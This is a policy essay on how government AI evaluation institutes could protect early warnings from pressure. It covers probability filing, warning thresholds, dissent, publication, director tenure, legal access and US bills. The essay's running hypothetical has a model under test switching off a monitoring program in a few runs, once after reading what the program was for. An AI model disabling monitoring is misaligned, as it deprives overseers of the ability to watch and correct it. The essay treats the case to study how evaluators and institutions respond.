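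METR's record so far counts against the idea that it flatters its host. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) called the evidence in an earlier Anthropic risk report inadequate, though it agreed with the report's conclusion. It even pointed out that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a negative one. Anthropic gave METR more access afterwards. But nobody outside knows which criticisms METR left out of its drafts, and a company that chooses its evaluators can pass over the ones it expects to be difficult.

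Governments that use outside evaluators don't fully escape this dependence. METR reports on its website that it partners with the UK AI Security Institute, provides technical assistance to the EU AI Office, and receives access and tokens from the companies it studies.

### An ambiguous result in the ordinary process

Maya, a hypothetical analyst at a government institute, is testing an unreleased model that a company has lent the institute for ten working days. In 200 simulated office tasks, the model switched off a monitoring program three times. Its predecessor never did so in 200 runs of the same test. If both models were equally likely to do this, all three cases would come from the new model about one time in eight. In one of the three runs, the model had first opened a file explaining what the program was for.

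Nobody asks Maya for a probability. She tells her team leader that she is worried, and he asks the company, whose engineers reply that the model probably misidentified the program as a stuck process. They may well be right, and there isn't time to run the test thousands more times. The team leader is also negotiating for early access to the company's next model, and Maya has thought about applying for a job there.

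Her draft states that the model disabled a monitoring program in 3 of 200 runs, once after reading what the program did. A colleague cuts the detail about reading because it comes from a single run. The company, which checks the draft for errors, suggests writing instead that the model "closed background processes". The department wants a summary at the top, and in it the team leader writes that the model "performed broadly as expected".

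Each of these edits is defensible, and nobody has threatened Maya. She never learns that another analyst on the team was more worried than she was. If the model later causes harm, investigators will find three odd runs in an appendix, and several people will remember having doubts.

### A different set of rules

An institute designed to protect early warnings could have eight rules.

1. On scheduled dates, every analyst who worked on a test files a probability for the same few questions, with reasons.
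2. The institute stores these estimates before anyone discusses them or drafts a joint text.
3. It decides in advance which results trigger a warning and who receives it.
4. Any analyst can attach a dissent to the final report, and managers can't edit or delete it.
5. The institute publishes its reports by default. A separate security reviewer can remove dangerous details but must say what kind of material is missing.
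6. The director serves a fixed term, and staff wait before joining a company they have tested.
7. The law gives the institute access to models.
8. Reviewers later judge warnings and failures to warn by the same standard.

An institute can schedule assessments independently of product launches. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four AI companies gave the evaluators access to their most capable internal models during a fixed one-month window.

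### Filing estimates before the discussion

Under these rules, Maya and four colleagues must each estimate by Friday how likely the model is to evade monitoring in real use and cause at least $1 billion of damage within six months of release. Maya answers 10%, and her colleagues answer 1%, 3%, 5% and 20%.

Because everyone has to file an estimate, she doesn't have to decide whether to speak, and an estimate of 10% doesn't make her the person who raised the alarm. A minister who sees the five estimates also learns that the experts disagree widely, which the phrase "performed broadly as expected" would have hidden.

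If 100 analysts each spend half a day a month on their estimates, the institute loses the work of only about three full-time people. A better objection than the lost time is that the estimates may be little more than guesses. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. If so, a probability of 10% may reflect Maya's temperament as much as her evidence. It helps to have her write down her reasons, so that readers can check whether they support the number.

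The incentive to please the boss also remains. If Maya's team leader can read her estimate, she may write 4% to avoid an awkward conversation. The institute could publish the five estimates without names and keep the names from line managers until after the next promotion round, although in a team of five a manager could probably guess who wrote which estimate.

### Deciding in advance when to warn

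The institute estimated before the test that another month of checks would cost the company $100 million. If the danger was real, the checks would avert $2.5 billion of losses. The extra checks were therefore worthwhile if the probability that the danger was real was above 4%.

The simplest trigger for a warning would be a median estimate above 4%. The median here is 5%, so the institute would warn. But if a manager persuaded the analyst in the middle to say 3%, the median would fall to 3% and the institute would not warn. An average is harder for one timid analyst to move, but a single colleague who says 90% could trigger a warning.

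The institute could also issue a warning whenever at least two analysts put the risk at 10% or more. Maya and her most worried colleague could then trigger a warning, whatever the median was. This would produce some false alarms. If each of five analysts independently had a 10% chance of badly overestimating the risk from a harmless result, this rule would trigger on 8% of harmless results, compared with 41% for a rule that required only one analyst.

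Setting the threshold before testing stops people from moving it once they know which model has crossed it. Companies' safety frameworks often allow this by using words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. The best objection to setting thresholds in advance is that nobody knows which measurements will matter next year. An institute that follows an outdated threshold may overlook a new danger or keep warning about an old one, so it should review its thresholds on a schedule and explain every change before the next test.

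Over-warning is also a serious risk. Even if the analysts are well calibrated, about 19 out of 20 disasters to which they assign a 5% chance will not happen. A company could cite all 19 of those warnings in a campaign to close the institute.

### What managers and companies could still remove

On Monday, the institute warns the company, the minister and a committee of legislators at the same time. Its director thinks the engineers' explanation is probably right and says so in the main text. Maya disagrees, so she attaches half a page pointing out that the model had read what the program was for. The colleague who said 1% attaches a note too, arguing that three runs are far too few to justify any delay.

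Journalists will tend to quote the most alarming of these dissents, and some analysts may start writing for an outside audience or a future employer. A length limit would help a little. The institute also has to protect staff who object, since many who used a similar process at the US nuclear regulator reported worse performance reviews afterwards.

The security reviewer, who had no part in the test and doesn't answer to the director, edits the public version. The reviewer removes the exact task that made the model switch off monitoring, because other people could copy it, and a detail of the company's training method. The public version keeps the five probabilities, the crossed threshold and both dissents, and includes a note describing the kind of material removed. The legislators' committee gets the full text.

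The strongest argument against publishing more is that describing what makes AI research faster could help competitors speed up too, which might increase the danger. Anthropic made this argument about METR's evidence. The argument can be correct and still serve the interests of the company making it, so the company shouldn't have the final decision. A government reviewer could also soften warnings, especially if ministers choose the reviewer.

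An institute that holds several companies' secrets would also attract thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In one, attackers stole an API key, and in the other, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. In an earlier account, METR (2026) described six levels of confidentiality, with the most restricted information limited to the researchers directly involved. These restrictions also make dissent harder, because an analyst who can discuss a result only within a small group has fewer chances to learn that others share her concern.

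METR acknowledges that disclosure rules might give developers an incentive to avoid discovering risks, according to a summary by PulseAugur. The institute could reduce this incentive by running its own tests and publishing which tests a company chose not to run.

### Directors who can stay and staff who have to wait

Maya's director would find it easier to publish the warning if nobody could dismiss him for it. A five-year term, with removal only for misconduct or incapacity, would last longer than most ministers stay in office. The drawback is that a bad director would be just as hard to remove.

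Protection from dismissal also raises a constitutional problem in the United States. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court struck down similar protection for the single head of a powerful agency. Congress might have more freedom to protect a subordinate official who tests models and publishes results but makes no policy. The decision to block a model would then remain with someone the president can dismiss.

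A waiting period would make Maya's hopes for a job at the company less of an influence on her. She might have to wait a year before joining any company whose models she had tested, while the institute paid her salary. At $120,000 each, 15 departures a year would cost the British institute $1.8 million, or about 2% of its budget. Five departures a year would cost the American centre 6% of its budget.

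Losing talent would probably be a bigger problem than paying the salaries. The people who understand these models best can earn several times as much at a company, and some would not join an institute if it meant a year away from the field. A strict rule might leave the institute with analysts who are very independent but miss the strange runs. A shorter ban that covered only the company whose model the analyst tested most recently would deter fewer people but also protect less.

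### Access by law

The ten-day loan was too short to settle what Maya had found. The institute has a legal right to access, so it requires the company to keep the model available for another month. The team relabels the monitoring program so that its purpose is obvious and repeats the test 2,000 times. The model switches the program off twice. Maya lowers her estimate to 2%, most of her colleagues lower theirs too, and the institute publicly withdraws the warning.

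Companies might cooperate less if access were compulsory. They could provide only what a legal demand required, and METR learned a lot from interviews and internal data that a narrow request might not cover. Companies could also delay releases in countries with strict rules. Even full access doesn't guarantee action, since bank examiners had compulsory access to Silicon Valley Bank and knew about many of its weaknesses.

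Still, compulsory access would remove one reason to soften a report, because Maya's team leader would no longer need to stay on good terms with the company to see its next model.

### Was the warning a mistake?

At the median estimate of a 5% chance of disaster, the extra month of testing was worth $125 million on average when the institute asked for it, and it cost the company $100 million. The warning was therefore justified, though only narrowly, and if the true probability was 3% it wasn't. The company's executives call it a false alarm because the company lost the money and no disaster followed.

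Reviewers could judge more fairly whether the institute should have warned if they saw only the file as it stood on the day of the decision and didn't know what happened next. This would limit outcome bias in ordinary cases, but it wouldn't work for a disaster that everyone has heard of.

Reviewers would also need to check assessments that didn't lead to a warning. If the institute makes 100 assessments a year and warns in 20 of them, reviewers who read only those 20 files can find needless warnings but not missing ones. They could pick another 20 files at random from the remaining 80 and ask the same question. They could judge both kinds of error by the same standard and still give misses more weight, because in Maya's case a miss would have cost 25 times as much as a needless test.

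The review would take up the time of experts who could be testing models. It would also be slow to show who is good at spotting risks early, because rare harms give so little feedback. An institute that promoted people on a short record would mostly reward luck.

### Bills before Congress

In Maya's case, access and the director's term are the protections that most clearly need legislation. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals in the US Congress, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

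The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. That would address the problem Apollo says it has met at OpenAI, because a company couldn't simply decide how much to show evaluators. But most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if it became law in spring 2027, they would begin only in late 2028.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This could reverse the usual career pressure, because officials, like drug reviewers, would be tempted to say no too often. Scoring needless delays as carefully as disasters would therefore matter more under this bill than under a system that only gives advice.

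Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. That makes the act easier to adapt as the technology changes, but an official who wanted to block a model would have no fixed standard to cite when the company or the White House objected.

All three proposals would put the new regulator in the department that already houses CAISSI. Unless the final law also protects the regulator's director and its right to publish, its staff could have guaranteed access to the models but still be afraid to report what they find.

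Congress could obtain some of the missing evidence by subpoena, which requires neither a new law nor the president's signature. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks legislators should see METR's full report. A subpoena would show legislators what one company knew in the autumn of 2026, but it wouldn't give anyone access to the next model.
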